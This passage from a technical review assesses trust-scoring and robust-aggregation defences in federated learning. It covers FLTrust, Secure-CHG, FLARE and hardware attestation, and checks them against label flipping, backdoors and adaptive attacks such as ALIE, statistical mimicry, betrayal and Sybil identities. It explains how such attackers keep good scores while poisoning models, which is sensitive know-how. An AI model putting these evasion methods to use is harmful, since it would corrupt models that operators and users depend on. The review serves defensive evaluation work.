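When the differences between clients were severe, a rejected update was about as likely to come from an honest client as from an attacker. Honest clients outnumber attackers four to one, so even a moderate error rate affects many of them. If the server withheld payment or reported a client to its owner after each rejection, about half of those penalties would fall on honest clients.

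The cause is again honest clients with unusual data. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) warns that these clients often set off false alarms in detectors based on distance or clustering. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), Krum may also switch between groups of honest clients from round to round, or choose an attacker's update that happens to fall between them.

The average rejection rate of 23 per cent doesn't show how rejections were spread among honest clients. Every honest client might lose about a quarter of its updates, or nine of the 40 might lose nearly all of theirs and the rest almost none. In the second case, the model could stop learning about anything that appears only in those nine clients' data. Overall accuracy was just 1.2 points lower than with dynamic trust alone, but MNIST has only ten classes, so most digits probably appeared in the data of several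 of the 50 clients. At an edge server with ten cameras, a rejected camera may be the only one that films buses. Shrestha and Joshi acknowledge that their totals do not show whether clients with skewed or small datasets suffer most.

A longer record would make a client's score more precise but would not correct this bias. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) designed a reputation that estimates how often a robust filter accepts a client's updates. They report that the scores closely matched the filter's rates of correct and false alarms. If a filter rejects an honest depot camera's updates in 60 per cent of rounds, a reputation based only on acceptance will settle near 0.4.

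### Stopping an attack without excluding anyone

Moderately reducing the attackers' weight can be enough to protect the model, so a server may not need to exclude anyone. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested this with FLTrust, which weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of an update computed from the server's own data. They used the ten clients and the sketch classifier from their earlier poisoning experiments, and gave the server 1,000 correctly labelled drawings. The table gives the attacks' success rates after 50 rounds.

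| Attack | Malicious clients | Plain averaging | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles relabelled as donuts | 3 of 10 | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| Backdoor | 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| Backdoor | 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| Backdoor | 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust stopped the label flipping and greatly weakened the backdoors, except when every client was malicious. It did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean drawings, and it added about 6 per cent to the running time. All ten clients had positive trust in every round, so these results did not come from excluding clients.

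FLTrust cut the label flippers' weight only from 34.3 to 19.0 per cent, but a rough calculation shows why this was enough. The three malicious clients held 64 per cent of the circles. If their influence on that class fell in proportion to their total weight, the effective share of false labels dropped to about 45 per cent. As the earlier examples showed, a simple model learns the false label only when it outweighs the true one, so the defence only had to reduce the attackers' influence until true labels were the majority for that class.

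A backdoor has no such threshold, because honest data barely contradict it. With three attackers, their weight fell only to 18.2 per cent, but the backdoor's success rate fell by more than 90 per cent. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute part of the difference to rescaling, which stops a malicious update from being larger than the server's own. With five attackers, the success rate was still rising slowly, from 3.0 to 4.0 per cent over the last ten rounds. FLTrust had delayed the backdoor, and a longer run might have produced a higher success rate.

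The test favoured FLTrust in two ways. The server's drawings came from the same collection as the test drawings, so its reference update was unusually good. Training changed only the last layer, where flipped labels are easiest to detect. Each setting ran only once, which is too few runs to establish small changes, but these reductions are far larger.

### Does detection get harder as training continues?

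An attacker's data conflict less with the model once it has learned part of the attack. Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, provides some evidence that this makes detection harder. The server in this study uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error which action will bring the best long-term reward. In each round, the network raises or lowers each client's trust, or leaves it unchanged, based on the direction and size of the client's update, the update's effect on validation accuracy and an estimate of the client's honesty from earlier rounds.

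The task was CIFAR-10 with ten clients, five of which took part in each round. A fifth of the participants planted a backdoor. In the baseline runs, the backdoor's success rate rose from 1 per cent in the first round to 43 per cent after 50 rounds. Over the same period, the chance that the detector rated a random malicious client as more suspicious than a random honest one fell from 73 to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The detection figures varied widely between seeds, but there was no sign that accumulating evidence helped the server.

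Palit compared the network only with other ways of controlling trust:

| Controller | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 61.5% | 41.4% |
| Linear version | 16.0% | 30.4% |
| Policy gradient | 15.9% | 26.9% |
| Random choices | 16.3% | 36.1% |

The other controllers' lower backdoor rates mean little, because their models had barely learned to classify images. This may be because the published averaging rule multiplies each client's parameters by its trust but doesn't divide by the total trust. If a controller lowers every client's trust to 0.5, all the model's parameters shrink by half, whether or not any client is malicious. Plain averaging doesn't have this problem and was the obvious baseline, but the study did not include it. The results therefore show that the Q-network did better than three poor controllers, but they don't show that trust scoring reduced the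 attack.

Removing signals made little difference. Backdoor success rose from 42.8 to 45.4 per cent without validation images, and to 47.0 per cent with direction as the only signal. Results varied by 4 to 6 points between seeds, so these gaps could be chance. The clients' data mattered more, with backdoor success at 61 per cent when clients had very different mixes of classes and 44 per cent when the mixes were nearly equal.

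Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, argue that late training is a general weak point. As the model converges, all clients' updates shrink, and so do the distances that rules such as Multi-Krum rely on. In their test on CIFAR-10, two of ten clients relabelled dogs as cats, and Multi-Krum's protection collapsed after about 20 rounds.

Their mathematical argument assumes that attackers keep their updates as small as honest ones. A client that simply trains on false labels does not limit its updates in this way, and in the MNIST experiment the attackers became easier to distinguish as training went on. The difference may be due to the type of attack. If a client mislabels every digit, its labels conflict with the predictions of a model that is 98 per cent accurate, whereas the labels of a client that relabels dogs as cats largely match the predictions of a weaker model that already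 mistakes many dogs for cats.

Secure-CHG therefore changes its method during training. In the early rounds, it removes updates that point away from the average or have unusual last-layer gradients. Once the loss stops falling quickly, it relies on each client's contribution. It multiplies the client's last-layer gradient by its loss, which Che and colleagues call hardness, to get a vector $x_k$. A group of clients $S$ then has the value

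$$U(S) = \lVert\bar{x}\rVert^2 - \lVert\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the group's mean vector and $\bar{x}$ is the mean for everyone. A client's contribution is its Shapley value, the average amount by which it changes a group's value over all the groups it could join. If an honest and a malicious client have gradients of equal size but losses of 0.2 and 2.0, the malicious vector is ten times as long, and the client is easier to detect. The server smooths the contributions into a trust score, which adjusts the clients' weights.

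The next table gives averages over rounds 21 to 50.

| Method | Attack success | Dogs recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 47.1% | 19.5% | 60.5% |
| Median | 34.8% | 28.0% | 60.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 42.0% | 27.6% | 61.1% |
| FLTrust | 50.8% | 19.9% | 62.4% |
| Early filters only | 33.1% | 35.8% | 61.3% |
| Contribution only | 67.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| Secure-CHG | 18.8% | 49.9% | 60.5% |

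The combination more than halved the attack's success rate. Some of the remaining 18.8 per cent may be ordinary error, since a small network mistakes some dogs for cats even without an attack. The contribution score alone was worse than no defence. Che and colleagues found that attackers not caught in the early rounds gained high contribution scores, which then gave them more influence. A trust system can therefore strengthen an attack if its early scores are wrong.

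The benefit varied with the task. Secure-CHG cut attack success from 40.8 to 24.9 per cent on images of steel defects, but only from 9.5 to 8.9 per cent on medical images. Against a 3-by-3-pixel backdoor, it cut attack success from 23.4 to 9.4 per cent.

Trust scoring again penalises some honest clients. The early filter removes clients in the lowest quarter of trust scores, or two or three out of ten in every early round, however many are malicious. That suited a test with two attackers but would discard honest clients in a network with none. An honest client with difficult images also has high loss, and Che and colleagues leave to future work how to tell such clients from attackers.

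### Why the numbers cannot be ranked

FLTrust's results depend heavily on the test. *Cost-TrustFL* (2025), included in the table, simulated 90 clients in three cloud regions and developed its own reputation method, which reached 86.7 per cent accuracy.

| Study | Attack | Measure | Plain averaging | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | 3 of 10 flip one class of sketches | Attack success (lower is better) | 12.6% | 0.8% |
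| Che and colleagues | 2 of 10 flip one class of CIFAR-10 | Attack success (lower is better) | 47.1% | 50.8% |
| *Cost-TrustFL* | 30% change CIFAR-10 labels at random | Accuracy (higher is better) | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| Sheikhi and colleagues | 7 of 10 use mixed attacks on 5G data | Accuracy (higher is better) | 47.3% | 74.0% |

The same defence nearly eliminated one attack that flipped a single class but did not help against another. The studies differ in the attackers' share, the data, the size of the model and the part of it that clients train, so we can't tell from these figures which difference explains the results. A new method that beats FLTrust by 20 points in one study may have done so only because the conditions suited FLTrust badly.

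Accuracy can mislead even when studies share it as a measure. On a public intrusion dataset that Sheikhi and colleagues also used, the reported precision and recall imply that about 12 per cent of the test records were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 88 per cent accurate. Bulyan had the second-best accuracy, 88.7 per cent, which is barely better than that, and it found only 29 per cent of the attacks. Hybrid Reputation Aggregation found 92 per cent, a much larger advantage over Bulyan than its accuracy of 96.6 per cent suggests.

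The studies with a plain-averaging baseline agree that trust scoring can reduce the damage from persistent attackers if the score measures something the attack changes. Validation accuracy works when attackers flip every label, and last-layer direction or loss can work when they flip one class. The studies disagree on the value of memory, and none cleanly separates its effect from that of the other parts of the score.

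These problems are common in the field. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark because most studies test attacks and defences in isolation and with inconsistent settings. *Decoding FL Defenses* surveyed 50 leading papers and found that about 30 per cent used only MNIST, which it calls intrinsically robust, and 40 per cent used simplistic attacks. Shrestha and Joshi's experiment also used only MNIST and simplistic attacks. Its results can still be used to rank the five methods it tested, because all five faced identical conditions, but 98.4 per cent on MNIST is no evidence that its defence is better than one that reached 60.5 per cent on CIFAR-10.

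## What happens when the attacker adapts to the trust score?

An attacker who knows how the server scores clients can try to do harm while keeping a good score. Trust scores usually rely on one or more of four assumptions: a client's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour, harmful updates look unusual, harm shows within one round, and attackers do not coordinate. An adaptive attacker violates the assumptions that the score depends on.

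How an attacker can adapt depends on what they control. Someone who can only feed a device false data can still choose when to do it and how many labels to change. An attacker usually has to control the client's software to make an update closely match honest ones. In most published tests the attacker has that control, so the tests are better evidence about the worst case than about adaptive data poisoning.

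### A trusted client that turns malicious

A client with a good record stays trusted for some time after it turns malicious. In the three-level score from *When Zero-Trust Meets Federated Learning*, a client with a long perfect record has a trust of 0.85. If the server rates every later round as unsatisfactory, trust after $k$ rounds is $0.01 + 0.84 \times 0.9^k$, which takes six rounds to fall below 0.5. Trust falls only if the server detects the harm.

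Zhang and colleagues, who designed that score, call this attack betrayal. Their defence first excludes clients with low trust. It then chooses the weights $p_k$ of the remaining clients to limit the damage from the worst possible betrayer:

$$\min_{p}\,\max_k\;\big[A_1\,p_k\sigma_k + A_2\,(p_k\sigma_k)^2\big].$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the random noise that client $k$ would add to its parameters, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are constants. The weights must add up to one, and the weighted average of the clients' trust must reach a set minimum.

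If every client would add the same amount of noise, the method caps every client's weight at the lowest level that still meets the trust requirement. Suppose three clients have trust of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the weighted average must reach 0.65. Equal weights give only 0.60. The best solution is weights of 0.417, 0.417 and 0.167, so the most trusted client gets no more weight than the next one.

However, the paper's own formula for the noise removes this effect. With the constants collected into $B$, it is

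$$\sigma_k = \frac{B}{p_k\,\epsilon_k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_k\sigma_k = \frac{B}{\epsilon_k},$$

where a smaller $\epsilon_k$ means a stronger attack. The weight cancels out, and the objective no longer depends on it. The server could still choose which clients to include, but it would have no reason to prefer one set of permitted weights to another. Zhang and colleagues adapted the formula from research on privacy, where a client with more data needs less noise to hide any single example. A betrayer has no reason to add less noise when its weight increases.

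Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 clients training on MNIST for 100 rounds, during which one trusted client began adding noise to its model. The training loss was highest with no defence, lower with the worst-case weights and lowest with no betrayal. One experiment varied $\sigma$ directly, so the simulation may have treated the noise as independent of the weights, in which case the cap would have worked. But they give only loss curves and did not compare their method with equal weights or the median, so it is unknown how much accuracy improved and how much of the improvement came from the optimisation.

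The test was also fairly mild. With equal weights, one client in 50 has 2 per cent of the influence, but one in ten at a small edge server has 10 per cent, and no cap can go below that without favouring other clients. The betrayer also added random noise to its update rather than altering its data. Such noise partly cancels out over several rounds, while false labels keep pushing the model in the same direction.

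A server can also prevent a client's good record from compensating for a bad update. Sheikhi and colleagues warn that attackers may behave well to gain trust and attack later. Their method multiplies a client's reputation by how close its model is to the others in the current round, so a client with a perfect reputation and a closeness of 0 immediately loses all its weight. If the server averaged the two numbers instead, that client would still score 0.5. Their main experiment used a mixture of attacks, such as flipped labels and noise, but did not test whether multiplying works better than averaging against a client that had first earned trust.

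Assumpcao and Villas limit the damage without identifying the client that turned malicious. If the model's error rises by more than a set factor, their server restores a saved model and lowers the reputation of every client that took part. This should work against a sudden, obvious attack, but a client that starts relabelling one class may not raise the overall error enough to trigger the rollback.

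Some research on adaptive attackers does not test defences against them. *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Selection for Robust Federated Learning under Adaptive Adversaries*, by Ahmed, Obaidat and colleagues, describes attackers who stay honest in the early rounds. In its defence, the server learns which aggregation rule to use in each round, partly from the clients' average trust. The paper reports 97.7 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 80.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 with two malicious clients out of ten, but the experimental set-up lists only flipped labels and random noise as attacks. It also describes some of its numbers as "derived by careful synthesis of referenced figures", so the results are weak evidence even for those attacks.

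### Harmful updates that look ordinary

Keeping a history does not help if the attacker can predict which updates the server will accept. The FLDetector defence predicts each client's next update from its previous one and the latest changes to the shared model, then removes clients whose actual updates keep differing from the predictions. *Decoding FL Defenses* independently tests it against attackers who know this rule and stay close to the predicted updates. The table shows the results when 20 per cent of clients were malicious. In the last two columns, clients took only one training step per round.

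| Dataset | Attackers missed, FedAvg | Honest clients flagged, FedAvg | Attackers missed, one step | Honest clients flagged, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 1% | 100% | 45% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 6% | 30% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67% | 17% | 33% | 35% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The study tested 32 combinations of dataset, training method and share of attackers. FLDetector missed every attacker in 20 of them and caught every attacker in only two. On MNIST with one training step, it would have removed almost half of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones.

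These figures measure evasion rather than damage, and an update very close to an honest one may do little harm. The same study provides some evidence about damage in its test of a recovery method, which retrains the model after an attack without the clients that a detector has flagged. When the detector missed 30 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the honest clients, the recovered model reached 67 per cent accuracy on FEMNIST, compared with 82 per cent without an attack.

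When the check behind a reputation score makes mistakes, the score reflects them. Bouchiha and Blanc simulated reputations using the error rates of several defences. With AutoDFL, one of these defences, malicious clients that planted stealthy backdoors kept reputations as high as about 0.85 when data differed between clients. With the two best filters, the average reputations of honest and malicious clients were at least 0.70 apart.

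Data poisoning can also be hard to notice, although the attacker has less control over the update. *DROP* (2025) reports that protection from FLTrust and the median weakened quickly as training continued. Two other defences weakened more slowly, but the backdoor's success rate fluctuated widely from round to round, so the operator might stop training in a round when it was high. *DROP*'s own defence kept backdoor success between 0.7 and 5.5 per cent across ten training configurations on CIFAR-10, with 20 per cent of clients malicious.

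Perifanis and Pavlidis found low backdoor success rates with FLTrust, but their experiment trained only the network's last layer. The deterioration that *DROP* reports is a reason to doubt that the rates would have stayed low in a longer run on a full network.

### Harm that builds up over many rounds

Late in training, honest updates become small and point in increasingly random directions. Che and colleagues show that if a malicious update perfectly imitates this noise, its cosine similarity with the average update is negative about half the time, as it is for an honest update. A server that checks only the sign of the cosine can't tell the malicious update from an honest one.

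But an update that perfectly imitates random noise also does no harm on average. To move the model towards an error, the attacker has to push consistently in some direction. A long enough record of updates can reveal this push, but a small push requires a very long record. If the push shifts one measurement by only a tenth of its normal standard deviation, the attacker's average takes 900 updates to reach three standard errors from normal. A client that takes part in a tenth of the rounds would need about 9,000 rounds to send that many.

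A server can sometimes do better by combining evidence from many parameters, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (2026) tests SafeguardSGD, a defence that does this. SafeguardSGD adds up each client's updates over windows of 10 and 30 rounds, measures how far the sums drift from those of the honest group, and removes a client when the drift exceeds 0.75. Honest deviations vary in direction, so they partly cancel. If a client's deviations instead added up at 0.04 per round, the server would remove it in the 19th round. At 0.02 per round, the total would reach only 0.60 by the end of the longer window, and the client would stay.

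SafeguardSGD removed obvious attackers within one to three rounds, and it can catch attacks too small to detect in any one round. This directly supports keeping a record of each client. But the attacker in the experiment was a single client that stayed malicious throughout, and the honest clients had similar data. It did not test an attacker who knew about the windows or changed behaviour between them.

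Defences that keep no record of individual clients, such as FLTrust, the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, have no comparable protection. Minghong Fang and Neil Gong, two of FLTrust's designers, later co-wrote *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), which reports that small, consistent harm accumulated over many rounds and defeated all four. The result fits the earlier theorem that such rules cannot remove all of the error, however long training lasts.

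### Attackers who work together

Attackers can collude most directly when clients rate one another. *PoCQ* (2026), which concerns federated learning without a central server, describes bad-mouthing, in which malicious participants vote against valid updates to damage honest participants' reputations. Sheikhi and colleagues mention the opposite tactic, in which attackers give one another good ratings. A server that calculates every score itself avoids both problems.

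Attackers can still affect one another's scores if the server compares clients within a round. In the earlier example of peer-relative screening, the one malicious camera among five lowered validation accuracy by 3.0 points, and the server rejected its update because its $z$ of −5.06 was below the limit of −3.5. If a second malicious camera joins with the same effect on accuracy, the median drops to −0.6 and the typical distance from it rises from 0.4 to 0.9. Both attackers then have a $z$ of −1.80 and pass the screen. Their utility scores are still low, at 0.14, so weighting by trust would limit their influence even though screening failed.

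The two cameras can cause this without communicating, as long as they flip the same labels. *XFED* (2026) tested model poisoners who do not coordinate, and found that FLTrust was the only defence that worked at every attacker share from 1 to 30 per cent on a dataset of shopping records. FLTrust compares each client's update with one computed from the server's own data, so its scores don't shift when several attackers send similar updates. A trusted reference is therefore one of the few tested defences against large numbers of attackers, provided the server's data are suitable.

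### FLARE and its mimicry benchmark

Younesi and colleagues tested their trust framework, FLARE, against a wider range of adaptive attacks than most studies. They trained models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, using 100 clients whose mixes of classes differed considerably. The server selected ten clients in each of 200 rounds.

FLARE calculates three scores for each client. The consistency score compares the direction of its update $u$ with a running average $\bar u$ of its own earlier updates:

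$$r_1 \leftarrow 0.7\,r_1 + 0.3\cos(u, \bar u).$$

The anomaly score depends on the distance $d$ between the update and the round's average, with each parameter scaled by how much it varies:

$$r_2 = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d \le 2.5\\ e^{-0.5(d-2.5)} & \text{if } d > 2.5.\end{cases}$$

An update at a distance of 4 therefore scores 0.47. As printed, this formula would give almost every client a score of zero, because the MNIST model has 431,000 parameters and adding up their scaled differences produces a typical distance of about 650. The experiments presumably used a distance adjusted for the number of parameters.

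The behaviour score is $r_3 = 0.7p + 0.3/(1+v)$, where $p$ is the share of recent rounds the client took part in and $v$ is the variance of its response times. FLARE's overall reputation is a weighted average of the three scores. The weights change during training, but a softmax keeps them fairly close together. If one score has an importance of 0.5 and the other two have 0.1 each, their weights are 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29.

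The threshold for full trust also changes:

$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4c - 0.5a,$$

where $c$ measures how far the model has settled and $a$ is the share of suspicious updates. With $c = 0.5$ and $a = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.60, and a client needs at least half of that, 0.30, to have any influence. Averaging the signals creates a weakness here. With equal weights, a client that scores 1 for consistency, 0 on the anomaly test and 1 for behaviour has a reputation of 0.67, so the server would trust it fully. Multiplying the signals, as Sheikhi and colleagues do with theirs, would give it no influence.

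The next table gives FLARE's accuracy with 20 per cent of clients malicious. On-off attackers alternate between honest and harmful updates. In ALIE ("a little is enough"), a 2019 attack, colluding clients keep harmful updates within the normal range of honest ones. Statistical mimicry, Younesi and colleagues' own benchmark, blends honest updates with imitations and adds a small, persistent push.

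| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 91.7% | 87.5% | 83.7% |
| Random noise | 90.6% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Enlarged updates | 91.9% | 89.4% | 85.5% |
| On-off | 92.5% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| ALIE | 86.3% | 29.3% | 22.6% |
| Statistical mimicry | 82.6% | 71.5% | 51.1% |

FLARE performed well against the first four attacks but failed against ALIE on the two harder datasets. The paper's abstract lists ALIE among the attacks under which FLARE maintains high accuracy, but this is true only on MNIST. Mimicry also did serious damage on SVHN, though less than ALIE.

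Younesi and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients only for the random noise attack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell gradually, from 92.2 per cent with 5 per cent of clients malicious to 90.6 with 10, 88.6 with 20 and 85.1 with 30. Noise is one of the easier attacks in the table, so these results don't show how FLARE would perform against more mimicry attackers, or how few ALIE attackers could ruin the model.

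The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as evidence that FLARE detects malicious clients, but these scores probably measure how well the model classified images. The score on MNIST with no attack is 0.958, even though there were no malicious clients to detect. The score under the ALIE attack on CIFAR-10 is 0.293, identical to the model's accuracy. Separate detection charts show FLARE ahead of seven other methods, including FLTrust, but only on MNIST.

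Younesi and colleagues designed both FLARE and the mimicry attack. They describe the attack as a way to evade traditional filters, and mention no step that adjusts it to FLARE's signals, weights or threshold. However, they checked some of FLARE's settings against various attacks on the same three datasets, and gave it special rules for enlarged updates, on-off attacks and label flipping. FLARE did well against those three attacks, and its worst results came from ALIE and mimicry, for which it had no such rule. The mimicry results are useful evidence about how FLARE handles an unfamiliar attack, but an attacker who had studied FLARE could do more damage.

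### Losing trust faster than gaining it

FLARE's main defence against on-off attackers is to add 0.05 to a client's reputation after a good round and subtract 0.15 after a suspicious one. The reputation therefore falls over time only if the server flags more than a quarter of the client's rounds. The on-off attackers in the experiment attacked in 30 per cent of rounds, so the server had to flag more than 83 per cent of those attacks to lower the attackers' reputations over time.

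Even with perfect detection, the average loss of reputation would be only 0.01 per round. If the server drew clients evenly, each client took part in about 20 rounds, so one that started at 0.5 would end at about 0.3. An attacker active in a fifth of its rounds would gain reputation on average.

A larger penalty would catch clients that attack less often, but it would also catch more honest clients. In Shrestha and Joshi's harder test, screening rejected an average of 23 per cent of an honest client's updates. Under FLARE's rates, an attacker active in 30 per cent of rounds would have much the same record as that honest client. Changing the penalty would affect both, so the server would need better evidence about each update to tell them apart.

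Younesi and colleagues tested this rule by removing it. Accuracy fell by 2.3 to 4.7 points under label flipping, 4.6 to 7.8 points under the on-off attack, and 7.8 to 11.4 points under ALIE. The rule's benefit is therefore not limited to the on-off attackers it targets. The test does not show how much of the benefit comes from the unequal rates and how much from having a memory at all. In the printed algorithm, the server recalculates a client's reputation from the three signals each time the client takes part, which overwrites the earlier gain or loss.

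In the same tests, removing the random noise that FLARE adds to clients' updates to protect their privacy lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 cases. This is hard to explain, because less noise should have made both training and detection easier. The measured benefit of the reputation rule therefore needs independent confirmation.

### FLTrust against an attacker who knows it

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against adaptive attackers when they introduced it in 2020. They gave the attackers full knowledge of the system, including every honest client's update and the server's reference update. In each round, the attackers searched for updates that would push the model as far as possible in the wrong direction after FLTrust had scored and rescaled them.

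When 20 per cent of clients were malicious, FLTrust's error rate on each of the six datasets was at most 4 percentage points higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 20 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for plain averaging. FLTrust still worked with up to 60 per cent of clients malicious on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and up to 40 per cent on the phone activity data.

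This protection depended heavily on the server's 100 correctly labelled examples. The table gives error rates as more of those examples came from a single class.

| Root examples from one class | Fashion-MNIST, labels flipped | Fashion-MNIST, adaptive | MNIST, adaptive | CIFAR-10, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 14% | 6% | 20% |
| 40% | 12% | 16% | 8% | 27% |
| 60% | 12% | 90% | 13% | 68% |
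| 80% | 14% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a root dataset with 60 per cent of its examples from one class was almost as good as a balanced one against label flipping, but useless against the adaptive attack. An operator who tested only against label flipping would miss this weakness.

The adaptive test has limits. The attackers planned each round separately, whereas later work by Fang and Gong shows how much harm can build up when an attack is consistent across rounds. Their search for the most harmful update was approximate, so a better search might have found worse ones. The test also shared the favourable conditions of Cao and colleagues' other experiments, in which every client took part in every round and trained for a single step each time.

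### What a fair adaptive test needs

In a fair test, the attacker knows the finished defence, including its settings. Cao and colleagues tested a version of FLTrust that also included the server's update in the average. Its error rate on MNIST was 8 to 10 per cent under four standard attacks, but 94 per cent under the adaptive one. With the standard attacks alone, this version would have looked only slightly worse than the original.

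*Decoding FL Defenses* recommends testing a defence against attacks tailored to it as well as the strongest existing attacks. The choice of attack can change the result considerably, even for a simple rule such as the trimmed mean. On Fashion-MNIST, with data that differed greatly between clients, the trimmed mean's accuracy was 59 per cent against an attack that pushes in a fixed direction and 51 per cent against one that adjusts to the data in every round.

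*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a larger gap for a detector called BackdoorIndicator. At the lowest noise level, it classified every client correctly under a distributed backdoor attack, and the model's accuracy was 80 per cent. Under an adaptive attack, it classified only 71 per cent of clients correctly, and the model's accuracy was 48 per cent.

The defences used for comparison also need to face attacks tailored to them. A comparison makes the new defence look worse than it is if only that defence faces an attacker who has studied it, and provides little evidence about adaptive attackers if none of the defences does. Cao and colleagues included an attack tailored to the median and the trimmed mean, but a tailored attack isn't always the most harmful. On CIFAR-10, the median's error rate was 75 per cent under the attack designed for it and 82 per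 cent under the one designed for FLTrust.

A test of a trust score with memory should use an attacker that plans over the whole training run. It should measure both the harm and the attacker's score, because a client that keeps a perfect score by doing no harm has not defeated the defence. In FedMHAR, described earlier, the server sends each client its trust value, so a malicious client could see how the server had judged its last update. A test of FedMHAR should let the attacker use this information.

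Data poisoning needs a separate test, because the attacker can't choose the update freely. The benchmark *SoK* by Zhang and colleagues notes that researchers often evaluate defences against model poisoning and data poisoning separately, which makes it easy to assume that success against one carries over to the other. A suitable attacker would control only the labels and choose in each round how many to falsify, if any. Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack, which adjusts the amount of mislabelled data to get past the server's rule, is a good starting point, but it would have to respond to a score that changes over time.

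Such a test could settle whether combining memory with robust aggregation helps. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* combines the two, but its attackers relabel every digit in the same way whenever they take part. In the test, clients should also join and leave as they do at the edge. *Decoding FL Defenses* describes FLDetector as unsuitable for large networks in which each client joins only a few rounds, because the server then has too little history to predict its updates. An adaptive attacker could similarly evade a trust score by attacking before the server has enough evidence to judge the client.

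## What would it take to run trust scoring in a deployed edge network?

In a simulation, the server knows which client sent each update and can read every number in it. A deployed network guarantees neither, because clients can change their names and many federated systems deliberately hide individual updates to protect privacy. The scoring also has to run on real devices, for an operator who doesn't know how many attackers to expect.

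### Tying a score to a device

Trust scoring doesn't work well if a client with a bad record can return under a new name and receive a newcomer's score. In a Sybil attack, one attacker appears as many clients at once. If an edge server has nine honest devices and one malicious one, the malicious device can make up half of the clients by using nine names. The median, Krum and any score that compares clients with their peers then lose the honest majority they need.

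Hardware can make it more expensive for an attacker to register extra names. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a chip that holds a private key and records hashes, or short fingerprints, of the software that the device loads. In remote attestation, the device signs these hashes together with the time and a random number, and the server compares them with the values it expects. If the server accepts only one name per chip, an attacker has to buy another chip for each extra name.

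*Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (Singh, Roy and So, 2025) combines attestation with a trust score for industrial sensors. Every device attests to its edge server before each round. A new device starts with a trust of 0.7 and gains 0.02 after each round in which its update looks better than average. A failed attestation or a rejected update halves its trust. If its trust falls below 0.6, the device goes into quarantine until it passes five attestations in a row, then returns with a trust of 0.65.

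With these numbers, every device goes into quarantine at its first rejected update, whatever its record, because even a perfect trust of 1 drops to 0.5. Multiplying trust by 0.8 instead would let a device with perfect trust stay out of quarantine through two rejections, but a newcomer would still be quarantined after one.

The rule penalises honest devices with unusual data. Singh and colleagues report that their filter rejects 8.2 per cent of honest updates when each device holds a single class. If every honest device faced that risk in each round and attested once per round, it would submit about 12 updates, the last of which would be rejected, and then miss five rounds. The five attestations check only the device's software, so they don't show whether the rejection was a mistake. A device with genuine software but false labels would also pass them.

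### What attestation leaves undetected

To measure how much attestation helps against poisoning, the same study simulated 100 devices under ten edge servers. The system trained an intrusion detector on industrial network traffic while 30 per cent of the devices flipped labels.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 94.2% | 67.8% |
| Attestation added | 94.3% | 68.1% |
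| Scoring by feature importance added | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| Full system | 97.8% | 93.2% |

Attestation alone gained 0.3 points, far less than the variation between runs. This is expected because an attacker who flips labels can still run the approved program on an approved device. The study's false acceptance rate of less than one in ten million applies to forged signatures, not false data.

Nearly all the protection came from the scoring. The edge server uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input feature contributes to a model's predictions, and scores each client by comparing its result with a reference. It rejects clients that score more than two standard deviations below the mean, and weights the rest by score, accuracy and the square root of their data size.

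The rejection rule cannot work as described against 30 per cent of clients. Attackers averaged 0.42 on this score and honest clients 0.89. With three attackers and seven honest clients at those values, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.22, which puts the cut-off at 0.32, below the attackers. In general, if a share $q$ of clients has the same low score, each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

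standard deviations below the mean, which is no more than two once $q$ reaches 20 per cent. The paper's proof uses the standard deviation of the honest clients alone, which would catch the attackers, but a real server doesn't know who is honest. The weighting may explain the good result instead. The scores alone would cut the attackers' share from 30 to 17 per cent, and their poor accuracy would cut it further.

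Attestation took only 0.4 seconds of a 28.2-second round in this test. The test emulated the TPM in software, and Singh and colleagues expect a real chip to add 5 to 15 milliseconds per device. The whole system nearly doubled the length of a round, mostly because of other features, such as training against deliberately altered inputs.

*Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications* (Ariffin et al., 2025) converts attestation results into points. A client earns 15 points for an unmodified training program and 5 each for few running processes, few open ports and no sign of a backdoor pattern in its data. The server also tests a small model that each client has trained on its own data, and awards 10 points to the best and 5 to any other with an F1 score above 60 per cent. A client that flips labels but runs genuine software could therefore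 collect 30 of the 40 points. Each client also submits a hash of its dataset, which exposes any later change but not labels that were already false.

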